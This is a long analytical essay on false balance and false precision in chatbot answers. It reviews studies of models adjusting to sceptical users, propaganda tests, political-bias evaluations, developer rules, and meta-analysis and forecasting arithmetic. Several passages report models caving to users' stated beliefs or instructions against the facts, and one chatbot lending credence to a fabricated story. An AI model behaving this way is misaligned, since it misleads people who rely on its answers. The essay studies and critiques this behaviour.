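When a strongly sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama's rebuttal was slightly weaker than it was for a neutral user, whereas its rebuttals of climate myths were stronger for sceptical users. In conversations where the user grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama's average assertiveness on climate change fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of basic facts weakened by 0.38 points and its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Cheon had only a modest number of items for these longer conversations, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

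Counting phrases would also miss a reply that gave sceptics half its length without using any phrase on Cheon's list, though the judge model might have caught it. All three models are far smaller than those behind popular chatbots, so Cheon leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

A July 2026 test of commercial chatbots better reflects what people use now. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, collected 15 false stories spread by China, Iran, Russia or actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that six popular chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

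NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. If an answer did only some of this, NPR called it muddled and counted it as a failure, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures.

The muddled answers are the closest to false balance. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it; the claim had appeared in a fake video that imitated the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation. A reader who got that far would probably think the invented story was still awaiting confirmation.

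By contrast, all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots also left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories.

Thirty questions is a small test, and Google objected that they were unlike normal use. They also concerned recent events, for which a model depends on whatever its search finds. The test didn't measure how the same chatbots handle evolution or vaccines, but recent propaganda should be harder for them because fewer reliable accounts exist.

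### Half balanced, compared with what?

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, appear to directly measure how often models avoid taking a side. They gave six models 160 prompts about ten topics, including abortion, gravity, the French Revolution and climate change. In each prompt, a user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Some prompts also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief, or on evidence that challenged it.

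Adas and colleagues compare several results with a baseline of 50%. This baseline makes sense for measuring obedience to the user's instruction. Suppose a user believes that gravity makes objects fall, and a model always says that it does. The model's answer matches the instruction when the user asks for support but not when the user asks for a challenge. Across the two requests, a model that ignores instructions and sticks to the facts will appear obedient exactly half the time.

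On climate change, 62.7% of answers were obedient. By the same arithmetic, the models followed the instruction regardless of the facts about a quarter of the time, assuming they stuck to the facts otherwise. On whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, obedience was 75%, which under the same assumption means they followed the instruction half the time. Some models defended "No" by invoking curved surfaces, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. They may have treated the request as a debating exercise, which would make these answers less alarming.

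When users stated a belief without asking for support or a challenge, the effect nearly disappeared. On climate change, 54.0% of answers agreed with the user, which was barely statistically significant. Adas and colleagues tested ten topics, so one result like that could easily arise by chance.

The 50% baseline means very little for "balanced" answers, which committed to neither yes nor no, because nothing in the design makes 50% the right rate. A sensible model would never give a balanced answer about gravity, but it might give one almost every time someone asks whether Averroes was the greatest philosopher in history. The right rate depends on the question, so no single percentage can be the baseline for all ten topics.

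The prompts also told the models to "Answer Yes or No", so a balanced answer was a failure to follow instructions. The rates of balanced answers ranged from 0 to 11%, and most were zero. A model that just followed that instruction would seem to avoid balance to a statistically significant degree when its rate was compared with 50%.

Adas and colleagues also interpret a high rate of balanced answers as resistance to the user's pressure. That may be right for abortion, but they also class climate change as an opinion-based topic, though the statement they test is that human activity is its primary cause. A model that declined to say yes or no to that statement would count as resisting pressure, even though its answer would show the same false balance that Boykoff and Boykoff found in newspapers.

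### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules are a possible cause of any drift towards the middle, but on paper OpenAI's call for something close to the opposite of equal space. Its published rules, the *Model Spec*, are revised from time to time. For questions with several serious views, they call for attention in proportion to each view's acceptance and supporting evidence. When NPR asked about its findings, OpenAI pointed to a passage in the latest version that tells the model to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support".

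However, how widely a view is accepted may not match the evidence for it. Almost all biologists accept evolution, while a sizeable share of the public in some countries rejects it. The rule works well if "acceptance" means acceptance among people who have studied the question, but including everyone would give creationism far more space than its evidence justifies.

OpenAI also tells its models not to offer "false neutrality", which in the *Model Spec* means staying neutral on a moral question when doing so would undermine fundamental human rights. For example, a model shouldn't be neutral about whether slavery is acceptable. A separate instruction to follow the evidence covers false balance about facts.

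Anthropic's equivalent is a long document called Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on questions that are contested because the evidence is ambiguous or people's values differ, and to state clear facts plainly even when some people won't welcome them. Anthropic describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone as "epistemic cowardice", and treats it as a breach of honesty.

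Both companies address uncertainty directly. Anthropic wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to follow the evidence even when an official scientific or government body disagrees. Following the evidence protects Claude from repeating an outdated official position, but it relies on Claude to recognise the rare cases where it has better evidence than the experts.

OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. The first version of the *Model Spec*, from May 2024, also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, "many scientists believe the Earth is round" is a worse answer than "the Earth is round" because it hedges needlessly.

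Neither company tells its models to treat settled questions as open. The rules could still have that effect if a model misjudges which questions are settled, because the instructions for open questions call for more than one side. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed". This helps when informed people disagree, but when a government plants a false story to dispute a true one, a model that notes the dispute gives the false story some of the credibility the government wanted.

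Written rules are also weak evidence of how chatbots behave. Developers use them to guide training, but training may not fully succeed, and the preference data discussed earlier can favour different behaviour.

### Scoring the two sides of a pair

Developers also test for political bias, and the way they score answers could push models towards the middle. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for roughly the same thing from opposite political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them.

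An automated grader, a version of Claude, checks whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of argument. It also records how often answers acknowledge the other side and how often the model refuses. On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four scores are close. Anthropic had an interest in the result, though it also tried other graders, including one of OpenAI's models.

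In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording for each topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model scored each answer individually from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and that emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones.

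Scoring a model on how equally it treats paired requests works only when both requests deserve equal treatment. Suppose a pair consists of two requests, one to explain why the measles vaccine does not cause autism and one to explain why it does. An honest model would answer the first thoroughly and correct the premise of the second, and a grader looking for similar depth and engagement would mark it down. A model that wrote two equally polished explanations would get full marks, although one would be false.

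Giving models credit for acknowledging the other side has a similar weakness. A model could raise its score by adding "however, some people disagree" to every answer, even when those people are wrong.

Human graders can have the same difficulty. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate eight chatbots' descriptions of sensitive subjects in 15 countries. Their "Balance" score, from 1 to 5, rewards including the relevant sides and treating them fairly, but its published definition doesn't cover how strong each side's evidence is. Accuracy had a separate score, so an answer that gave a fringe claim equal standing might still lose points there.

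Their results suggest that neutral wording can also hide well-supported facts. The chatbots scored well for neutrality, with country averages from 3.75 to 4.69, but less well for balance, often because they left out people, events or points of view. When discussing West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long-running independence movement, the chatbots tended to mention "long-standing tensions" and gave less space than specialist reporting does to allegations of abuses by the security forces. Some of those allegations may be contested, but calling a well-documented abuse part of a "tension" makes it sound like a disagreement between two parties.

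### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models that US federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be politically neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas", of which diversity, equity and inclusion is the order's main example. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

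The first condition, truthfulness, does not support false balance, because it calls for uncertainty only where the evidence is in doubt. A company that followed it to the letter would have its model say plainly that human activity is warming the climate. The order's opening complaint is also about facts. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings.

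The second condition is more likely to cause trouble, because officials have to decide what counts as dogma. The order's account of diversity, equity and inclusion mentions concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These involve moral and political judgments, but also questions researchers can study, such as whether employers respond differently to identical job applications under different names. A cautious company might make its model noncommittal about the research as well as the politics, because losing a federal contract would be expensive and the order allows agencies to charge a company for removing a model that breaks the rules.

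The administration's *AI Action Plan*, released the same day, adds to this concern. It recommended that the government remove references to misinformation and climate change, among other subjects, from its standard guide to managing AI risks. This suggests that the administration regards climate change as a political subject, though the recommendation doesn't set rules for how models answer questions about it.

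It is reasonable to worry about the order's effect on false balance, but it is unclear whether the order has changed any answers. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance that relies largely on documents that companies supply about their models and on ways for users to report bad answers. A good test would be to put the same factual questions to versions of a model from before and after the order and compare how firmly they answer, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

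### Facts first, then values

Developers can reasonably answer the objection about paired prompts by pointing out that they aim these tests at political disagreements, not settled science, and measure factual accuracy with other tests. OpenAI treats one-sided coverage as a fault only where more than one legitimate perspective exists, which would exclude the claim that vaccines cause autism. Many of Anthropic's prompts ask for an argument or an essay, and a person who requests the case for one side knows the answer will be one-sided, so two equally good opposing essays on gun laws needn't mislead anybody.

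This works only if somebody has sorted the topics correctly, and many political topics, such as the minimum wage, mix questions of fact with questions of value. One proposal is to separate the two before scoring. A grader would first list the factual claims in an answer and check each against the evidence, including whether the answer was as confident as the evidence allows. The grader would then compare how fairly the answers treated people with different priorities. Under this method, the model that corrected the user about vaccines and autism would pass the first stage, and the later comparison could not lower its score from that stage.

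Facts can never be separated perfectly from value judgments. A writer can report only true facts and still favour one side by choosing which to include, and a word such as "reform" or "crackdown" can add a judgment to a factual sentence. People also mistake factual questions for matters of judgment, as Adas and colleagues did with the cause of climate change, or matters of judgment for factual questions, as Boykoff and Boykoff arguably did with climate policy. But if graders have to write down which claims they consider factual, others can at least check the list.

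A simpler improvement would be to add some pairs in which equal treatment is the wrong answer. A test could mix prompts about gun laws with prompts about whether the 1969 Moon landing took place, and give points for balanced answers to the first kind and one-sided answers to the second. A model that had learned only to treat both sides equally would then lose points on the Moon landing prompts.

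## How do such answers mislead the people who act on them?

False precision and false balance do harm only when somebody believes them or acts on them. The experiment on soft corrections showed that a chatbot's indirect wording can leave readers unaware that a statement is false. But much of the research on exact numbers and balanced presentation is older and concerns human advisers, film critics and economists, so it applies to chatbots only if readers respond to them much as they do to people.

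### Digits as a sign of knowledge

In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published a study of how people judge advisers who give exact numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants saw other people's answers to questions about quantities, some exact ("2,611 miles") and some round ("2,600 miles"). They thought the people who gave exact answers were more confident.

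In the second part, 163 people played a paid game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what products cost. Audience members suggested prices such as $60 or $63, and each player chose which of them would advise in later rounds. Players preferred advisers who suggested more exact prices. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that this preference is based on apparent confidence, not expertise, and that a charlatan could exploit it by adding digits.

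The preference for precise answers has some basis when the answers come from people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. An estimate's precision also provided information that the person's own confidence rating didn't. Someone who knows a distance only roughly will usually say "about 2,600 miles", so a listener can reasonably take 2,611 as a hint that the speaker looked it up.

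A precise number is a less reliable hint of accuracy when it comes from a chatbot, because a model can write 2,611 as easily as 2,600. More precise answers may still be more accurate for well-documented facts but not for obscure ones. Researchers could test this by repeating Welsh and colleagues' analysis on a model's answers.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* describes precision as something readers may take as a sign of expertise, unless it seems unwarranted. People who follow elections will doubt a forecast that a party will win 41.37% of the vote. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well, where they are least able to judge how precise an answer can be.

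Rounding can mislead readers too. A contributor to *Confidence confusion*, another LessWrong discussion, considers a best estimate of 31.5%, give or take 2.5 points. Saying "31.5%" overstates the speaker's certainty, while rounding to "30%" misstates the best estimate. The contributor would state the margin for a technical audience but sees no clean solution for other readers. Overstating the certainty is the worse error, though. By the usual convention, "31.5%" implies a margin of 0.05 points, which is fifty times too narrow, while "30%" is off by 1.5 points, which is within the real margin.

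A figure may influence even readers who distrust it, through anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little from it. Round numbers can also act as anchors, so removing the decimals from an unsupported figure wouldn't prevent this.

### Two comments and a table

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether presenting both sides and then saying how many experts are on each is enough to correct false balance. The study involved no AI.

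In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. The panel strongly supported two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed.

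Some participants saw only the table. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and the instructions told them that the comments came from opposite sides. Both groups saw the same vote, but those who read the comments thought the economists agreed less on the two statements with strong support. The comments made little difference on the divided statements.

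In a question that has a correct answer, Koehler asked how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share the same opinion. The answer is about 87% for the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% for the minimum wage. Participants who read the comments also distinguished less sharply between strong and weak agreement on this question, so a stricter idea of what counts as "agreement" can't fully explain the effect. But the effect was not statistically significant when he asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement.

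Participants who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the well-supported statements to guide government policy. This question is the closest the study comes to measuring a decision. Showing the table before or after the comments made no significant difference, but the order of the comments affected answers to the policy question. The average rating was 3.25 out of 5 when the economist who agreed came first and 2.87 when the one who disagreed came first.

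Koehler's other experiments used film reviews. Participants estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, of ten unnamed films after seeing how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. The excerpts narrowed the average gap between estimates for good and mediocre films by about one point in the first experiment, less than half a point in the second, and between four and five points in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt as they read it. This suggests the effect grows when people pay attention to the opposing comments, as they probably would in an article or a chatbot's answer.

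In the third film experiment, participants who had read the excerpts also thought critics agreed much less in general. The wording of the question may explain part of that result. Koehler asked whether "the reviews" of a film often disagreed, and these participants had just read the two most extreme reviews of every film.

A chatbot's answer can easily have the same structure, with a sentence about the consensus followed by a paragraph for each side. Koehler's results suggest that the sentence won't fully correct the impression the paragraphs leave. They don't establish this for scientific questions, because he tested only economic statements and unnamed films, on which participants were unlikely to have strong opinions.

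Newspaper research fills some of that gap. Koehler describes experiments by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues in which readers of "balanced" articles about vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts than other readers did. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) likewise reports that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the consensus on climate change. But in one older study that Koehler reviews, reading articles with opposing views increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another.

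Readers may also change their impression of what experts think without changing their own views. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* lists climate experiments in which telling people about the scientific consensus had no effect on their beliefs or their support for policies. If stating the consensus doesn't change people's views, obscuring it may not either. But views on climate change are unusually hard to change, since most people made up their minds long ago. A patient reading about an unfamiliar cancer treatment may have only the chatbot's answer to rely on.

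### The four-metre wall

An invented compromise can lead to a bad decision even if nobody misreads it. Suppose a town expects a flood, and the evidence equally supports two forecasts, one of a 2-metre crest and one of a 6-metre crest. A wall costs $1 million per metre of height. A wall as high as the crest keeps the water out, but if the water comes over the top, it does $20 million of damage.

| Wall | Cost of the wall | Chance the water comes over | Expected damage | Expected total |
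|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 m | 2 | 50% | 10 | 12 |
| 4 m | 4 | 50% | 10 | 14 |
| 6 m | 6 | 0% | 0 | 6 |

A chatbot that averaged the forecasts would answer "about 4 metres", and the town would build the worst of the three walls, because a 4-metre wall costs more than a 2-metre one without stopping any more floods.

If the chance of the high crest is q, the expected cost is 2 + 20q for the 2-metre wall, 4 + 20q for the 4-metre wall and 6 for the 6-metre wall. The 4-metre compromise costs 2 more than the 2-metre wall whatever the odds, so the choice is between 2 metres and 6, and the 6-metre wall is better once q is above 20%. "Between 2 and 6 metres" would be an accurate answer, but it could mislead the town in the same way, because many readers would take 4 metres to be the most likely crest height when it can't occur.

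False balance is expensive when it moves the estimated chance of the high crest across the 20% threshold. Suppose the evidence puts that chance at 2%, which gives the low wall an expected cost of 2.4. If a chatbot gives both forecasts equal space and the town treats them as equally likely, the town will build the high wall, whose expected cost is 3.6 higher. If the evidence had put the chance at 98%, the same false balance would have cost nothing, because the high wall is also the right choice at 50%.

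Surplus digits can cost more. Suppose instead that the crest could be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.9 metres, with every height equally likely, and a chatbot says "2.40 metres", the correct midpoint. A town that built to that height would pay 2.4 for the wall and face a 50% chance of losing 20, for an expected total of 12.4. A 2.9-metre wall would cost 2.9 and keep out every flood. The extra half metre is a safety margin, which engineers call freeboard, and the answer "2.40 metres" makes it look unnecessary.

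Averaging is still the right method for some purposes. Go back to the two crests of 2 and 6 metres, and suppose that the town only wants to enter a forecasting contest in which the penalty is the square of the error. For a forecast of f metres, the expected penalty is

½(f − 2)² + ½(6 − f)² = 4 + (f − 4)²

The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, 4 metres, where it is 4. For forecasts of 2 and 6 metres, it is 8. The mean gives the smallest expected squared error for any set of possible outcomes. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, every forecast from 2 to 6 metres would have the same expected miss of 2 metres.

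Losses work differently for the flood wall. A wall one centimetre too low causes the same loss as one two metres too low, while each extra metre of height adds a loss of only 1. So the average that wins the contest is a poor height for the wall. A reader can work out the best choice in either case from the two crests and their odds, but not from the average alone.

### Cheese, consultants and refunds

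Google's advertisement for the 2025 Super Bowl showed the owner of a Wisconsin cheese shop using Gemini to write product descriptions. The generated text included the claim that Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption". Futurism's *Google Retroactively Edits Super Bowl Ad to Remove Embarrassing Error* (2025) recounts that a user on X pointed out the error, an expert consulted by *The Verge* rejected the figure, and Google removed it from the video on YouTube.

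Google said the figure was based on several websites. If so, Gemini repeated a falsehood rather than inventing one. The figure was more a plain error than a case of false precision, though the range may have helped the error go unnoticed, since "50 to 60 percent" sounds like an estimate that allows for uncertainty. The known consequences were embarrassment and a re-edited advertisement.

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, a report on how organisations use advanced AI, but withdrew it after apparent AI hallucinations came to light. This account comes from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, so it needs better confirmation. It is unclear whether the errors included invented figures.

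Some harms are clearer when a chatbot gets a rule wrong. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes an airline whose chatbot caused a refund dispute. The airline lost money over the dispute, incurred legal fees and got bad press. New York City's chatbot suggested actions that would have broken city and federal laws. The overview presents fines as a risk to users, not as something that happened. Both chatbots gave definite instructions without good grounds, but the instructions didn't depend on an invented number.

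*The $67 Billion Numerical Hallucination Problem*, by Yaseen, gives an example that may be more typical of an office. An AI summary reports that daily users grew by 34%, a manager shares the figure with the whole company, and three days later the data team finds that growth was 19%. Yaseen gives no company or date, so this appears to be an illustration, not a documented case. It is still believable, because both numbers look as if they came from a database.

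### Where did the $67.4 billion come from?

Yaseen also writes, without naming a source, that invented numbers cost technology companies $67.4 billion a year. The same figure appears in many articles about AI errors, but usually as the worldwide cost of all hallucinations in 2024, which is a much broader category.

The figure dates back to at least May 2025, when *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 2025) credited it to AllAboutAI's *AI Hallucination Report 2025*. Spivack doesn't say what counted as a loss, which companies reported one or how anyone added them up, but by the end of the article he calls the total "documented losses".

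Other writers credit the figure to different sources. Four Dots also names AllAboutAI, but DesignRush's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits Four Dots. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits "Nova Spivack's research", and Chrisman Commentary (2026), a newsletter, credits Korra, which it describes as an AI data analytics firm. ViviScape adds a projection of $112 billion for 2025.

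At least two of the credits lead back to AllAboutAI, so the agreement between these pages is mostly repetition. Someone who checked three of them could easily think three organisations had arrived at the same number. A chatbot with web search could make the same mistake, particularly since models in the experiment with conflicting tables gave extra weight to a claim that appeared twice.

The number is also suspiciously exact. Taken literally, $67.4 billion means someone knew the world's losses to within $50 million, or less than a tenth of a percent. Yet Four Dots says most organisations have no structured process for measuring what hallucinations cost them, and DesignRush says most have no data on how often their AI tools are wrong. If both are right, it's hard to see how anyone could have calculated the total to three digits.

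The $67.4 billion total is also hard to reconcile with another figure in Spivack's article, a cost of about $14,200 per employee per year for dealing with hallucinations. At that rate, $67.4 billion would cover fewer than five million employees worldwide. Both figures could be right if the total excludes the time people spend checking AI output, but Yaseen says it includes that time.

A second statistic shows how a claim can become stronger as people repeat it. Spivack cites a Deloitte survey in which 47% of business users of AI admitted making a major decision based on "potentially inaccurate" AI content. Four Dots describes them as executives who used "unverified" content. Roaming Pigs says 47% made major decisions based on "hallucinated content". Potentially inaccurate or unverified content can still be right, so the last version claims far more than the first.

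The true cost of AI errors could be higher or lower than $67.4 billion. Anyone using the figure in a budget should first ask how AllAboutAI calculated it.

### What people learned from chatbots

If chatbots regularly misled people, those who used them for research should end up worse informed than those who searched the web. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in Britain in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. Many of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the tested models.

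They first surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had asked one about current affairs or politics in the past four weeks. When a separate question asked about sources of political news, only 9% named chatbots.

In the main experiment, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

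| Change in agreement on a seven-point scale | Chatbot | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

So both groups became slightly better informed. The chatbot group also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20.

The results are too uncertain to show that chatbots raised knowledge "to the same extent" as search. Research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they support their claim by pointing out that the interval covers this whole range. But to show that the two methods are practically equal, the interval would have to fit inside the range, and it extends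 beyond it on both sides. Chatbots could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

In follow-up experiments with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. They found no sign that either instruction changed what people learned compared with the ordinary model. This is reassuring about flattery, although the same caution about "no difference" applies.

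The study is still the best evidence here that using a chatbot doesn't generally leave people misinformed, and it tested real conversations rather than the short printed comments Koehler used. But it wasn't designed to detect false precision or false balance. A participant who correctly learned that a crime rate had fallen would count as better informed, even if the chatbot had made up the size of the fall. An average can also hide a small number of people who were badly misled. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, which, unlike most chatbots now, couldn't search the web.

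### When a vague answer costs more

The British results are also a reason not to make chatbots hedge everything. The answers helped people in that experiment, and would presumably have helped them less if each had said only that opinions differ and more research is needed. Vague words can mislead a decision-maker as badly as a false number, as they did when President Kennedy was told that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success.

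The harm a vague answer does depends on what the reader does next. Suppose the town with the two forecasts asks a chatbot how high the water will rise, and it replies that floods are hard to predict. If the town then builds nothing, its expected cost is 20. Even acting on the invented compromise of 4 metres would have lowered that to 14.

If the town responds to the vague answer by hiring an engineer for 1, and she reports both crests and their odds, the town will build the 6-metre wall and pay 7 in total. The vague answer would then be much better than the compromise, which would have given the town no reason to call her. A chatbot that said "either 2 metres or 6, and the evidence supports both equally" would also have saved the town the engineer's fee.

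## When is a synthesis legitimate, and what must its label say?

Sometimes the sources give several answers and the reader needs one, as when a doctor has to choose a dose or a council has to adopt a plan. Combining the sources can then be reasonable, if there is an argument for the combination and the reader can tell who made it. The argument differs for measurements, forecasts and people's wishes.

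### Two studies of one drug

Suppose two studies test the same blood pressure drug. In one, the drug lowers pressure by 10 points, and in the other by 30. Each result has a standard error of 1, meaning that chance typically puts it about 1 point away from the true value. A doctor asks a chatbot how well the drug works.

Statisticians combine studies by meta-analysis, which usually means taking a weighted average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook used by the medical review network Cochrane, describe a common version that gives each study a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Precise studies therefore count for more. For results Y and weights w, the formulas are:

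pooled result = Σ(w × Y) / Σw

standard error of the pooled result = 1/√Σw

Both weights are 1, so the pooled result is 20 and its standard error is 1/√2, or about 0.7. The 95% interval runs from 18.6 to 21.4.

This is the fixed-effect method, which normally assumes that every study estimates the same underlying effect. That is hard to believe here, because chance would typically separate two such estimates by about 1.4 points, and these are 20 apart. The answer "20, give or take 1.4" is an invented compromise, since neither study found anything like it. It is also falsely precise, because its margin is narrower than either study's.

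The standard error doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the weights. Two studies that found 19.5 and 20.5 would also have given 20 with a standard error of 0.7, and that would have been an excellent answer.

Researchers therefore check for heterogeneity separately. They take each result's distance from the pooled figure, divide by its standard error, square it and add up the squares. The total, called Q, is 10² + 10² = 200. With k studies that shared one true effect, Q would average k − 1, which is 1 here. A common measure of heterogeneity is

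I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 199/200 = 99.5%

So nearly all the variation between the two results reflects real differences rather than chance. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that people often misread I² as the size of those differences. Results of 19 and 21 with standard errors of 0.1 would also give 99.5%, although few doctors would care about a two-point gap.

### An average with a wider margin

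Random-effects meta-analysis drops the assumption of a single true effect. It treats the studies as estimating different but related effects, and it estimates both the average effect and how widely the effects vary. Deeks and colleagues call the DerSimonian-Laird method the simplest version. It estimates the variance of the true effects as

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 199/(2 − 1) = 199

The method adds this to each study's own variance of 1, which makes 200. The average is still 20, but its standard error is now √(200/2), or 10, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 40.

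That interval is much better than 18.6 to 21.4, but it is still too narrow. The calculation treats 199 as known, although two results give only a very poor estimate of how much effects vary in general. *Random effects meta‐analysis* cites earlier work showing that the conventional approach can produce falsely high precision. A method that allows for having only two results multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96. The interval then becomes −107 to 147, which is too wide to help the doctor.

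The interval also describes the average effect, not the effect a particular group of patients should expect. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of trials. The first contains eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with results that differed only by chance. The second contains 80 made-up trials with results that varied widely. Both sets gave the same average and standard error, but a doctor should interpret them differently.

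Higgins and colleagues recommend also predicting the effect in a new, similar study. A rough prediction for the blood pressure drug ranges from −14 to 54, even if we treat 199 as exact. The drug might therefore lower blood pressure a lot in the next group of patients, or raise it.

Suppose a reader notices that the first study gave patients 10 mg a day and the second gave them 30 mg. If the dose explains the gap, a doctor who prescribes 10 mg should expect a fall of about 10 points, one who prescribes 30 mg should expect about 30, and the average of 20 is wrong for both. This explanation would replace one useless range with a precise answer for each dose. It would need checking, because the studies could differ in many other ways, and a trial that compared the doses directly would be much better evidence.

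Pooling is therefore legitimate when the studies measure the same thing in similar enough circumstances, and when the answer reports how much the effects vary. Higgins and colleagues rule out pooling if the effects are unrelated. In its training slides, Cochrane advises reviewers who find heterogeneity to check for data entry errors, look for an explanation and reconsider how they measure the effect. The list also includes "Do not synthesize results".

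### Why averaging forecasts works

At a livestock fair in 1906, visitors guessed how much meat an ox would yield. The English scientist Francis Galton collected 787 of their guesses. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox yielded 1,198.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose three engineers predict that a bridge repair will take 40, 65 and 75 days, and it takes 55. They are off by 15, 10 and 20 days, while their average, 60, is off by only five. For any set of forecasts,

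squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

For the engineers, that is about 242 − 217 = 25. The variance can't be negative, so on this measure the average is never worse than the typical forecaster, though the best forecaster may still do better.

The gain depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of σ, any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ, and all the forecasters share a bias of b. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is

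b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If σ is 10 days and the errors are unbiased and independent, the average of 100 forecasts will typically be off by one day. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the average will typically be off by about seven days, and adding thousands more forecasters will hardly help. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias at all.

Forecasters who have all read the same article share its errors. Similarly, if a model is asked the same question ten times, whatever it learned wrongly will affect every answer. Asking different models may help less than it seems to. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions in groups of five AI agents and reports that the groups started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human citizens' assemblies. They discussed political questions, not forecasts, but a similar lack of variety in forecasts would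 limit how much averaging could improve them.

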